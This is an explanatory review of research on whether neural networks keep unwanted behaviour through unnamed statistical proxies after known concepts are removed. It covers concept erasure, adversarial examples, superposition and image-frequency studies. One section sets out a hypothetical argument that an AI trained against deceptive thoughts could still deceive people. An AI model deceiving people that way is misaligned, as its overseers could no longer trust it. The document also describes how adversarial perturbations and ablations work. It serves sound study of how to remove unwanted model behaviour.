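# Do large neural networks learn statistical proxies that survive the removal of known concepts?

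## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the program's general structure, and a training procedure changes the weights until the program does well at some task, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Because no person picks the weights, no one knows in advance which features of the data the trained network will respond to. One way to control such a network is to find a concept inside it that people recognise, such as gender or knowledge of how to make a toxin, and remove it. Some researchers doubt that this will work, because large networks may also depend on statistical patterns that nobody has named, and those patterns may keep the unwanted behaviour going after the concept is removed.

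Suppose a network reads short biographies and suggests either "nurse" or "doctor" for each person. An auditor finds a unit that becomes active for biographies of women and pushes the answer towards "nurse". She sets the unit to zero and runs the biographies again. The network still suggests "nurse" more often for women than for men, because the colleges people attended, the hobbies they list and small habits of phrasing correlate with gender and push the answer the same way. Chris Olah imagined the first half of this hypothetical example in *Interpretability* (2021), a call for research proposals. He wrote that an auditor who found a "female" unit exciting a "nurse" unit and inhibiting a "doctor" unit would probably conclude that the network was biased. This report adds the deletion and its failure to remove the bias.

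In this example, gender is a known concept, a property that people can name and label and that a method tries to remove. The colleges and the habits of phrasing are proxies, other patterns in the data that predict the same label or support the same behaviour. A proxy like the name of a women's college is easy to find if someone looks for it. The harder problem is proxies that nobody has thought of and that people may be unable to see.

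### Four links

The claim is a chain of four statements, and each can fail on its own.

- Existence: the data contain patterns that predict the right answer and that people have not named.
- Use: trained networks pick up these patterns and depend on them.
- Scale: networks trained with more computing power depend on them more.
- Removal: taking the known concepts out of a network therefore leaves its behaviour in place.

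Evidence for one of the claim's four links doesn't establish the others. A dataset can contain many unnamed patterns that a network doesn't use. A network can also use such patterns so little that deleting the known concept still ends the behaviour. And removal can fail in a small network, in which case the failure isn't due to scale. No published study appears to test all four links together on one of the largest current models, so the evidence covers the links separately, and much of it comes from smaller networks.

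### Why training picks up patterns without names

In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes training as a way to get programs that people do not know how to write by hand, such as good image classifiers. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) contrasts this with classical statistics, where a model has only the structure that the statistician gives it. A modern network starts out unorganised and acquires its structure during training.

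A very small model can show how training picks up a pattern nobody has named. Let y be +1 for a nurse and −1 for a doctor, with equal numbers of each. Let x₁ be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let x₂ be +1 or −1 according to some unnoticed pattern in the wording. The model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "nurse" when s is positive. Training lowers the average of a penalty, log(1 + e^(−ys)), which is large when the score has the wrong sign. If both weights start at zero, the first training step changes each weight by half the step size times the average of y·xᵢ. That average measures how often the feature and the label agree, whether or not anyone has named the feature. If gender matches the occupation in 80 percent of cases, its average is 0.6, and if the wording pattern matches in 65 percent, its average is 0.3. The first step therefore increases both weights, w₁ by twice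 as much as w₂.

How the weights change over the rest of training depends on whether the wording pattern adds information about the occupation that gender does not. If the pattern matches the occupation 65 percent of the time among women and men alike, it does add information, and full training leaves both weights positive, at about 1.39 for gender and 0.62 for the pattern. If the pattern instead depends only on gender, matching it 75 percent of the time whatever the person's job, it still matches the occupation 65 percent of the time. But it adds nothing to what gender already provides, and full training returns its weight to zero. Only the first pattern supports the use link, even though both predict the label equally well on their own.

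Unlike this model, real networks must also build their features from raw pixels or text. Training shapes those features in the same way, by strengthening whatever lowers the penalty.

### Reading a concept, switching it off, and three kinds of survival

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A representation is one of these lists, computed inside the network for a particular input. To find out whether a representation contains a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test whether it does through ablation, in which they switch off or replace part of the network's internal activity and watch what changes in the output.

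In the biography model, ablation means setting x₁ to zero. Before ablation, the model outputs "nurse" for every woman and "doctor" for every man, whichever kind of wording pattern the data contain. After ablation, its outputs depend on which kind the data contain.

| After deleting gender | Wording adds information about the job | Wording only echoes gender |
|---|---|---|
| A probe guesses gender correctly | 59% | 75% |
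| Women who get "nurse", no further training | 59% | 50% (no preference) |
| Women who get "nurse", after further training | 59% | 75% |

Each row measures a different sense in which something can survive removal. Residual information means that some probe can still read the concept afterwards. Continued use means that the network, without further training, still behaves as before by relying on other patterns. Relearning means that the removed ability returns after some further training. The right-hand column shows why using one word for all three causes confusion. In that column, the biased behaviour stops completely after the deletion, although a probe can still read gender quite well. Half of the biased behaviour returns after further training, when 75 percent of women and 25 percent of men get "nurse". Before the deletion, every woman and no man did. Concept erasure alters a representation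 so that a stated class of probes can no longer read a concept from it, which addresses residual information directly and the other two only indirectly.

A behaviour can also persist because the deletion was incomplete. Olah points out that many units in real networks respond to several unrelated things at once, and he imagines a "wheel/female/tree" unit that excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" unit, among other units with overlapping roles. An auditor who switches off the first unit damages the network's handling of wheels and trees, and may leave much of its information about gender in other units. If the bias persists, the network may still be using gender. Continued behaviour is evidence for proxies only if the known concept is actually gone.

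### Two meanings of "high-frequency"

Some versions of the claim describe the unnamed patterns as "high-frequency", which has two meanings that call for different experiments. In signal processing, it refers to fine detail. Grain and thin edges have high spatial frequency because brightness changes quickly across them, while broad shapes have low spatial frequency. In ordinary speech, it means occurring often, so the patterns would be small regularities that recur throughout a dataset.

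A pattern can vary finely within an image without recurring across images, or the reverse. The grain in one photograph changes from pixel to pixel and may occur in no other picture. If a hospital scanner makes every X-ray slightly brighter, the added brightness hardly varies across each image but recurs in thousands of them. Blurring the images removes the grain but leaves the added brightness, which may be the better clue to where the patient was treated. Text has no brightness, so people who make the claim about language models usually have to mean recurrence.

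### Where the worry comes from

The claim comes from several people in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. They have written down parts of it for different reasons and with varying confidence.

Evan Hubinger (2019) described an early and much-cited version of the claim in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Hubinger's version is a curve that relates how capable a network is to how easily people can understand it. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat more capable models are hard to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and instead use confused ones that only roughly match them. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and more familiar. For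 example, Hubinger says that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. This trend stops around human-level performance, when networks start to use concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

Hubinger warned that the post was entirely his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time. He was much more guarded about the curve in a later comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, writing that he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as "a vague intuition" and that people should not take it too seriously. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the curve fits language models.

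Even taken at face value, the curve supports the four links less than its reputation suggests. It predicts that networks' concepts become more familiar as the networks grow from weak systems to human-level ones, which is the opposite of the scale link in its plain form. Strange concepts appear below the crisp stretch because the network is too weak to learn the right concept, and beyond it because the network has found a better one. The curve also has no bearing on whether deleting a familiar concept would leave an alien one that serves the same function.

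"Alien" is also a weaker word here than it sounds. When a reader asked about AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program, Olah answered that it probably had abstractions that human players lack, and that he hoped people could still understand them with effort. He said much the same of ordinary image classifiers, from which he had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. On this view, a pattern without a name is often one that nobody has yet made the effort to learn. The existence link still holds on that reading, but a patient designer could then add the new concepts to the list of known ones and delete them too.

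Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) went much further in *AGI Ruin*, writing that an advanced AI does not think in the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He applied this to GPT-3, an existing language model. John Wentworth (2024) reasoned in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if human concepts have no faithful translation into a system's internal terms, interpretability can offer only rough correlations that break under new conditions, and the mismatch grows with the system's power. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10 to 20 percent. He leans towards the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world has natural divisions that almost any capable learner will find, so most human concepts do translate. In reply, Yudkowsky narrowed his claim. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, and he expects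 the big differences to be in concepts that depend on the thinker's own makeup, such as "easy to understand" or human values.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also distinguishes between kinds of concepts, which matters for choosing experiments. The essay argues that advanced systems will probably invent new concepts in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own, but that there is little reason to expect this for everyday objects. People decide what counts as a dog, and there may be no better way to predict their decisions than to use the features they use. This argument is reasonable for a system that has learned what people mean by "dog". It is weaker for a network that has only learned to score well on a fixed collection of dog photographs, because any pattern that correlates with dogs in that collection will improve its score.

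### What depends on the answer

Designers remove concepts from models for different reasons, and the reason determines which kind of survival matters. If a company removes gender from a hiring tool, the danger is that the tool may keep using it and rank people as before. If the designers remove a dangerous skill from a model that anyone can download, relearning matters at least as much, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. All such plans assume that what was deleted is what the model actually uses.

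Olah distinguishes between known and unknown safety problems, and deletion leaves out the unknown ones. Developers can test for and correct a problem they anticipated, but they have no comparable plan for one that nobody thought to look for. In Hubinger's account, an auditor who finds that a model has learned "some sort of potentially dangerous proxy" discards the model and trains another instead of deleting the proxy. This avoids the question of what would remain after deletion, but the auditor still has to recognise the proxy first.

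Deception raises a further difficulty. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) uses an invented story, not an experiment, to argue that a system trained to avoid deceptive thoughts may still end up deceiving people. His reason is that general problem-solving habits that look harmless individually can combine to the same effect whenever deception would serve the system's aims. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* concludes that developers must tie what they train against very closely to what they care about, and that the absence of deceptive thoughts is too loose a stand-in for not being deceived. Deception could therefore continue without any hidden statistical pattern. The designer could name every concept in the network and still find nothing to delete except general skills that the system needs for its ordinary work.

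## Do images contain predictive patterns that people cannot see?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. For example, an image classifier may answer "plane" for an altered photograph of a dog that looks unchanged to a person. The attacker uses the network's weights to work out which way to change each pixel to lower the penalty for the answer "plane", moves all the pixels a small step that way, and repeats. Whenever the total change exceeds a fixed limit, the attacker scales it back.

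The limit is often a distance. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and the distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Many of the experiments below use a limit of 0.5. If the change is spread evenly, each number can move by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

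Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the altered pixels in adversarial examples often change real patterns that predict the right answer on new photographs but that people cannot see. Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as defects and blamed them on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or on accidents of the training data. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, such patterns exist in images, as the claim requires.

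### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a task with two classes. Let x be an image and let y be its label, +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that over the whole dataset it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Writing E for an average over the data and δ for any change the attacker may make, Ilyas and colleagues define three kinds of feature:

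- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is robustly useful if E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, so that it still tends to have the right sign after the worst change the attacker can make.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

The average in the first condition is the same quantity that set the first training step in the nurse-and-doctor model.

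A feature can be both reliable and fragile, as an invented example shows. Suppose two independent measurements describe each image. The first is a visible pattern that averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is a faint pattern that averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The visible pattern alone identifies the class 84 percent of the time, and the faint one alone does so 98 percent of the time because it varies so little within each class. After scaling, their usefulness is 0.71 and 0.89. If an attacker moves the image by a distance of 0.2, the usefulness of the visible pattern falls to 0.57, while that of the faint pattern falls to −0.89, which means it now points to the wrong class.

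When each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of this sort, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance. Here the weights are 1 and 40. A typical image from the positive class scores 1 + 4 = 5 before the attack and 1 − 4 = −3 after it. The classifier gets the attacked image wrong because it gives the faint pattern the large weight that makes it most accurate on unaltered images. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the faint pattern. Adversarial training uses images that have already undergone the worst permitted change, so relying on the faint pattern increases the network's training error.

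### Taking the faint patterns out of a dataset

Nobody can list the faint patterns in real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues indirectly separated them from the visible ones. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "dog" and "frog", and with ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, far fewer than current language models have.

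They first trained a network adversarially, so that it would depend mostly on robust features. For each training photograph, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the network represented it in nearly the same way as the original. They then gave the rebuilt picture the original's label. In principle, the rebuilt picture contains the features that the adversarially trained network uses, and anything else in it comes from a random picture and is unrelated to the label. For comparison, they also rebuilt the dataset using an ordinary network. The table gives the accuracy of new networks on real test photographs, before and after attacks of two sizes.

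| Training images and method | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the adversarially trained network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

In the third row, changing only the training data gave the new network much of the resistance that normally requires adversarial training. The last row is more direct evidence that images contain predictive patterns people cannot see. To a person, the pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network look more like the random photographs that Ilyas and colleagues started from than like the photographs whose labels they carry. Yet a network trained on these pictures classified 87.7 percent of real photographs correctly.

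### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment uses adversarial examples as training data. Ilyas and colleagues gave each picture a new label, then altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave that label as its answer. In one version, they moved every label to the next class in a fixed list, so that dogs became "frog" and frogs became "horse". In the other, they chose the new label at random. In both versions, a person would think nearly all of the training set was mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues trained fresh networks on the altered pictures with the new labels and tested them on unaltered photographs with the true labels. They repeated the experiment on larger ImageNet photographs of nine groups of animals.

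| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Animal photographs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7 percent accuracy is the most informative result, because it would be much lower under the other explanations. Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. If the alterations exploited quirks of the first network that have nothing to do with real frogs, the fresh network would learn to associate those quirks with "frog". Unaltered photographs don't contain them, so it would do no better than guessing. If it learned from what people can see, it would label frogs as horses, as its training data did, and score close to zero. The only remaining source of correct answers is something in the small alterations that also occurs in real frogs.

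Ilyas and colleagues measured how much the visible content influenced the same network by scoring it against the shifted labels. It matched 16.2 percent of them. The result reversed when they made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, which should not respond to faint patterns. The fresh network then matched 5.8 percent of the true labels and 65.5 percent of the shifted ones. The first network also scored 44 percent on CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of new photographs, so its result cannot come from repeated use of one test set.

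The random-label version is weaker evidence than its higher scores suggest. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a small alteration can slightly strengthen a visible pattern as well as reverse a faint one. With random labels, the visible patterns start out unrelated to the label, so even slightly strengthening the matching one gives the fresh network a visible pattern to learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features and reached 23.5 percent. He compared this with 88 percent, which is the score for the animal photographs. The CIFAR-10 score was 63.3 percent, so leakage may account for a larger share of it than he stated. On the shifted labels, his classifier scored 6.8 percent, which is below chance, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the network's 43.7 percent.

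Wrong labels can also teach a network without any invisible patterns. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on normal test images. He regards the adversarial experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that a moderately accurate model might label a horse on green grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green, and a second model can then learn the link between green and frogs from that mistake. This seems right, and since green is a visible cue, learning from mislabelled data does not by itself show that a network used invisible patterns. The case for invisible patterns therefore depends on the alterations being small and on the labels being shifted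 so that visible cues led to the wrong answer.

### Adversarial examples that contain nothing useful

An attack can also succeed without using any real pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built alterations that pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others of the same design on the right one. Real patterns should affect all eleven networks, so these alterations mainly exploit the quirks of one. They fooled their target 99.3 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7 percent of the time, whereas the standard attack fooled the new network 82.5 percent of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these alterations, the network trained on the altered images learned only from their visible content, getting 2.8 percent of the true labels right and matching 70.8 percent of the shifted ones.

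He also built a dataset with no faint patterns in it. The pictures were all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple classifier for these pictures can withstand very large changes. But when he trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test picture. Some adversarial examples therefore come from defects in the network and not from faint patterns in the data.

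Engstrom and colleagues agreed with all of this and said they had never claimed otherwise. They had argued that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, so repairing defects will not eliminate the problem. They added that Nakkiran's result fits their account, since the alterations that failed to fool other networks were also the ones a new network learned nothing from. The reply is sufficient to defend the claim that such patterns exist, and Nakkiran himself writes that the standard attack finds features.

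Nakkiran's results weaken one part of the reply, the claim that networks trained on the shifted labels prefer the faint patterns to the visible ones. They did in the original experiment, by 43.7 percent to 16.2 percent. When Nakkiran allowed larger changes, with a distance limit of 2.5, the standard attack produced a narrower margin of 33.2 to 27.3. When he instead limited how far any single number in an image could change, the networks favored the visible patterns by 40.4 to 23.7. How strongly networks favor one kind of pattern over the other therefore depends on how the experimenter alters the images.

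Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because one can take any visible pattern and add a term that is zero on every real photograph but grows quickly when someone changes a pixel. The sum is useful and non-robust, although everything useful about it is visible. Engstrom and colleagues answered a similar construction by Goh, arguing that an attack on such a feature would reverse only the added term. The fresh network would then learn to associate the visible part with the wrong label and fail on normal photographs, which it did not. They concede that the definition is too loose, but the experiment tests something stricter.

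### Do the patterns matter under other kinds of training?

All of these networks learned from labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a pattern that helps only in this kind of training is not really informative. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 as described above, once with robust features and once with non-robust ones, and trained networks on each version by three methods that use no labels. In the first, the network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture. In the second it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in the third to remove added noise. They then trained a probe to name the class from each network's representations, and divided the probe's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves on the original pictures.

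On CIFAR-10, the robust version kept at least 79 percent of the original accuracy under every method, while the non-robust version fell to 31 percent under the worst method. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where the non-robust version kept 65 percent of the accuracy with labels, 14 percent with noise removal and 7 percent with the method that compares altered copies. Similarly, adversarial examples fooled networks of different designs when all of them had learned from labels, but mostly failed against networks trained by another method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features happen to go with the label and are useful in one kind of training but not in others.

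The low scores have a simpler possible explanation. Each non-robust picture looks like a random photograph unrelated to its label, and the pattern that does relate to the label is faint. Training without labels doesn't push a network to single out that pattern, so the network's representations will mostly describe the random photograph. If this explanation is right, the low scores show that the patterns are inconspicuous, which everyone already agreed on, but not whether they predict the class. The result still matters for the use link, because it suggests that how engineers train a network affects which invisible patterns it learns.

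Li and colleagues also weakened the evidence from the first experiment. They used AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, to test networks trained with labels on the robust pictures. The networks kept 18.9 percent accuracy at a distance limit of 0.5, close to the original figure. They kept 12.4 percent under a limit on the change to each single number, and networks trained with the label-free methods had almost no resistance. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore gives less protection than the original table indicates, and vulnerability must come partly from the networks.

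### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can still represent 100 of them by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Each active feature then slightly activates the ones it overlaps with. On normal inputs these errors are few and small, and the network can suppress them by subtracting a constant.

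An attacker can make the errors add up. Suppose a "frog" feature has an overlap of 0.2 with each of 99 others. Activating one of those by 0.1 adds 0.02 to "frog", which is too little to have an effect. Activating all 99 by 0.1, each in the direction that increases "frog", adds about 2, twice as much as a change of the same total size could add through "frog" alone. The change looks like noise because it mixes 99 unrelated features.

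Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, since sparser data leads to more superposition, and found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of the same kind of network, had already found that vulnerability closely follows the number of features per dimension, but its claims about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice were tentative. Gorton and Lewis also found an effect in the reverse direction, with adversarial training reducing superposition. Overlaps between features were about twice as large in networks trained without it.

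The evidence from a real network is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in one. Gorton and Lewis instead used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The more strongly an image network, ResNet18, had been trained against attacks, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its representations. They take this indirect measure as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects superposition with vulnerability to attacks, using synthetic toy models and public datasets.

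If interference alone explained adversarial attacks, the shifted-label experiment should have failed. The alterations would activate "frog" through traces of wheels, fur and windows, and the fresh network would learn to associate "frog" with those traces, which real frogs do not contain. Gorton and Lewis answer that attacks contain combinations of features that are useful in their own right. This concedes that images contain predictive patterns people cannot see. On this account, though, such a pattern might be a faint mixture of ordinary features, many of which people could name individually.

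Some evidence suggests that people can make out more than they think. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that, for two methods of generating adversarial images, people's choices matched the machine's labels well above chance. This does not show that people could do the same with the tiny alterations used here, where the original dog or frog is still clearly visible.

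### Small sets of pixels that mean nothing to people

All the evidence so far comes from pictures that someone altered to fool a network or rebuilt from a network's representations. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) only deleted pixels. They blanked out the pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture one by one, each time choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until 5 percent were left. The remaining pixels, about 51 out of 1,024, were scattered and kept their original colours. A ResNet18 that classified about 95 percent of whole pictures correctly was right on 94.8 percent of these remnants, and was on average slightly more confident about them. Four people shown such remnants named the right class 19.2 percent of the time. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for a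 network's confident classification of a picture from parts that mean nothing to a person.

New networks trained only on the remnants also classified matching remnants of test pictures with 95.0 percent accuracy. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on 10 percent of each picture's pixels reached 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with about 77 percent for one trained on whole pictures. Adversarial training did not prevent overinterpretation in the one network where this was tested.

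These accuracies overstate how much information the pixels themselves contain. The pixels were selected because they supported the answer of a network that had processed the whole picture, so the selection can reveal that answer to the new network, much as a student's underlining can reveal the student's opinion. Random pixels avoid this problem. Networks trained on a random 5 percent of each picture scored 51.3 percent, which is much lower but still five times the accuracy of guessing. Carter and colleagues did not test people on random pixels, and the people they did test could not practise on examples.

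Some of the patterns that Carter and colleagues found are easy to name on inspection. In ImageNet, the pixels that sufficed for "giant panda" included bamboo, those for "pizza" traced the edge of the plate, and those for "traffic light" lay in the sky. An auditor could add these proxies to a list, along with the rulers in photographs of suspicious moles, an earlier medical example that Carter and colleagues mention. The scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 are harder to describe, and they differ between networks. Pixels that were enough for one ResNet18 to reach 94.8 percent accuracy gave only 25.8 percent for a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights. Several unnamed patterns in the same picture can each be enough to identify it, and which one a network relies on depends partly on chance.

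### How much of what a network uses is invisible?

The shifted-label experiment shows that some patterns in photographs that people cannot see do predict the class of new pictures. Researchers still dispute how much an ordinary network relies on these patterns, and none of the accuracies above measures this. The 43.7 percent comes from a network trained on pictures whose visible cues all pointed to the wrong class, which does not happen in ordinary training. The 4.4-point drop in accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does not measure it either, because that network may have made up for the lost patterns with visible ones that an ordinary network neglects. Engstrom and colleagues also do not claim that every network will learn a useful non-robust feature just because the data contain it, since some features may be learnable only by certain network designs. To estimate how much a trained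 network relies on one kind of detail, researchers have to remove that detail from the pictures and measure how much accuracy the network loses, as studies that filter images by spatial frequency do.

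## Which level of image detail do trained networks use?

A digital picture is a sum of striped patterns, or waves of brightness, that differ in width, direction, strength and position. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of times it repeats across the picture. Researchers filter a picture by removing the waves of certain frequencies and rebuilding it from the rest. Filtering experiments mostly provide evidence about the use link, and they use networks that are small by current standards.

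### Splitting a picture into waves

A row of four pixels with brightnesses 10, 6, 2 and 2 is the sum of its average, 5, and two waves. The slower wave completes one cycle across the row and adds 4, 2, −4 and −2. The faster wave, which is the fastest that four pixels can hold, changes direction at every pixel and adds 1, −1, 1 and −1. Without the faster wave, the row becomes 9, 7, 1 and 3, which looks much the same. The faster wave alone doesn't show that the left half is brighter than the right.

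For a picture N pixels wide and N high, the Fourier transform computes the strength and position of every wave:

F(u, v) = (1/N²) Σ x(k, l) · e^(−2πi(uk + vl)/N)

Here x(k, l) is the brightness of the pixel in column k and row l, and the sum runs over all pixels. The wave completes u cycles across the picture and v cycles down it, so its overall frequency is √(u² + v²). A low-pass filter keeps only the waves below a chosen frequency, a high-pass filter keeps only those above it, and a band-pass filter keeps only those between two limits.

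In natural photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. A wave that repeats 40 times across the picture is typically about a tenth as strong as one that repeats four times. A low-pass filter can therefore discard most of the waves and leave a picture that people easily recognise.

### Testing networks on filtered pictures

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) wanted to explain why networks do so well on new photographs but fail on adversarial examples. They suspected that training and test photographs share many superficial statistics, so a network can score well without learning anything more abstract. To test this, they needed pictures with the same visible content but different statistics.

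Jo and Bengio made two altered versions of CIFAR-10. For one, a low-pass filter kept only the waves that repeat up to 11 times across the picture, about 37 percent of all the waves. For the other, a filter deleted a random tenth of the waves, the same ones in every picture. They judged that the objects remained easy to recognise in both versions, although they did not test this on a group of people. They then trained 200-layer networks on each version and tested them on all three, including the original. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

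| Training pictures | Tested on whole pictures | Tested on low-pass pictures | Tested on randomly filtered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 94.8% | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Low-pass | 93.7% | 92.9% | 82.9% |
| Randomly filtered | 93.5% | 65.8% | 94.1% |
| All three versions | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.7% |

Removing fine detail from the pictures more than quadrupled the errors of the network trained on whole pictures. A network trained without that detail did almost as well on whole pictures. Ordinary training therefore made the network sensitive to fine detail that adds about one point of accuracy. The effect was smaller on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where the error rate rose from 1.9 to 8.3 percent.

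Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn "surface statistical regularities" instead of high-level concepts. The results support a milder conclusion. The network was still 76.6 percent accurate without any fine detail, so it either got most of its answers from broader patterns or could fall back on them. Some of the drop in accuracy may also have occurred because the filtered pictures looked unfamiliar. A network that has learned the shape of a frog may detect it through sharp edges, which the filter softens. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio doubted that this made the network learn concepts, and compared it to adversarial training, which protects against some attacks but not all.

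The largest gap in accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.3 points for both the 200-layer and the 92-layer networks. This is evidence against the scale link, but it is weak because depth is only one way to enlarge a network and all of these networks were small.

### Training on one band at a time

Filtering pictures at test time shows what an existing network can do without certain waves. Finding out what a network could learn from those waves requires training a new one on them. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) did this with a ResNet-50 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*. They filtered every training and test picture at 256 by 256 pixels and trained a separate network on each band.

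One band contained only frequencies between 30 and 45, whose waves repeat every six to nine pixels. Ramesh and colleagues write that people cannot recognise pictures filtered to this band, but the network trained on them classified more than 65 percent of the test pictures correctly, where guessing would score 0.1 percent. Accuracy was above 60 percent for every band they tried.

These scores are even partly because a band of fixed width contains more waves at higher frequencies. The band from 30 to 45 has about five times as many as the band from 0 to 15. Ramesh and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 using principal component analysis, which ranks patterns by how much the pictures in a dataset differ along them. The top five patterns account for 90 percent of the variation and the other 3,067 for the remaining 10 percent. When every band had the same number of patterns, the band with the least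 variation gave an accuracy of only 20 percent, twice the rate of guessing.

The faint patterns are real signal, though. Ramesh and colleagues estimated the camera noise in a collection of outdoor scenes that includes driving footage, and found it weaker than even the faintest pattern. Many bands were also good enough on their own to estimate distance and motion and to label the parts of a scene. In sound recordings, the quickly changing features distinguished bird calls and monkey calls nearly as well as the slowly changing ones.

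Ramesh and colleagues then took a network trained on unfiltered ImageNet pictures and removed all frequencies below 30 from the test pictures. Its accuracy fell to 0.1 percent. On CIFAR-10, removing the strongest patterns also reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. They conclude that trained networks mainly use the strong, coarse part of a picture and largely ignore the rest.

The 0.1 percent shows that the ordinary network could not work from fine detail alone. It may still have used fine detail in whole pictures, as Jo and Bengio's results suggest some networks do. Removing everything below 30 also removes the average brightness and most of the contrast, which leaves pictures unlike any the network was trained on. A network that adds up coarse and fine evidence can fail when either is missing.

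A designer could have stopped this network from recognising objects by removing the coarse part of each picture, because the network did not use the fine detail that remained. But a new network could learn to do most of the task from that detail. A removal can therefore work against a trained network but offer little protection against further training, even when the remaining patterns played no visible part in the original behaviour.

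### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Two bands can each predict the label because they carry the same information about it. To measure this, Ramesh and colleagues used a method that divides what two sources, X₁ and X₂, reveal about a label Y. Redundant information (R) is available from either source alone. Unique information (U₁ or U₂) is available from only one of them. Synergistic information (S) appears only when someone combines the two. Writing I for the amount of information, measured in bits:

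- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S
- I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

If X₁ and X₂ are both copies of a yes-or-no label, they hold one bit of redundant information about it, and losing either copy loses none of that information. Now suppose that X₁ and X₂ are random bits and the label is "yes" exactly when they differ. Either bit alone gives no information about the label, but both together determine it, so the one bit of information is purely synergistic and losing either source removes all of it.

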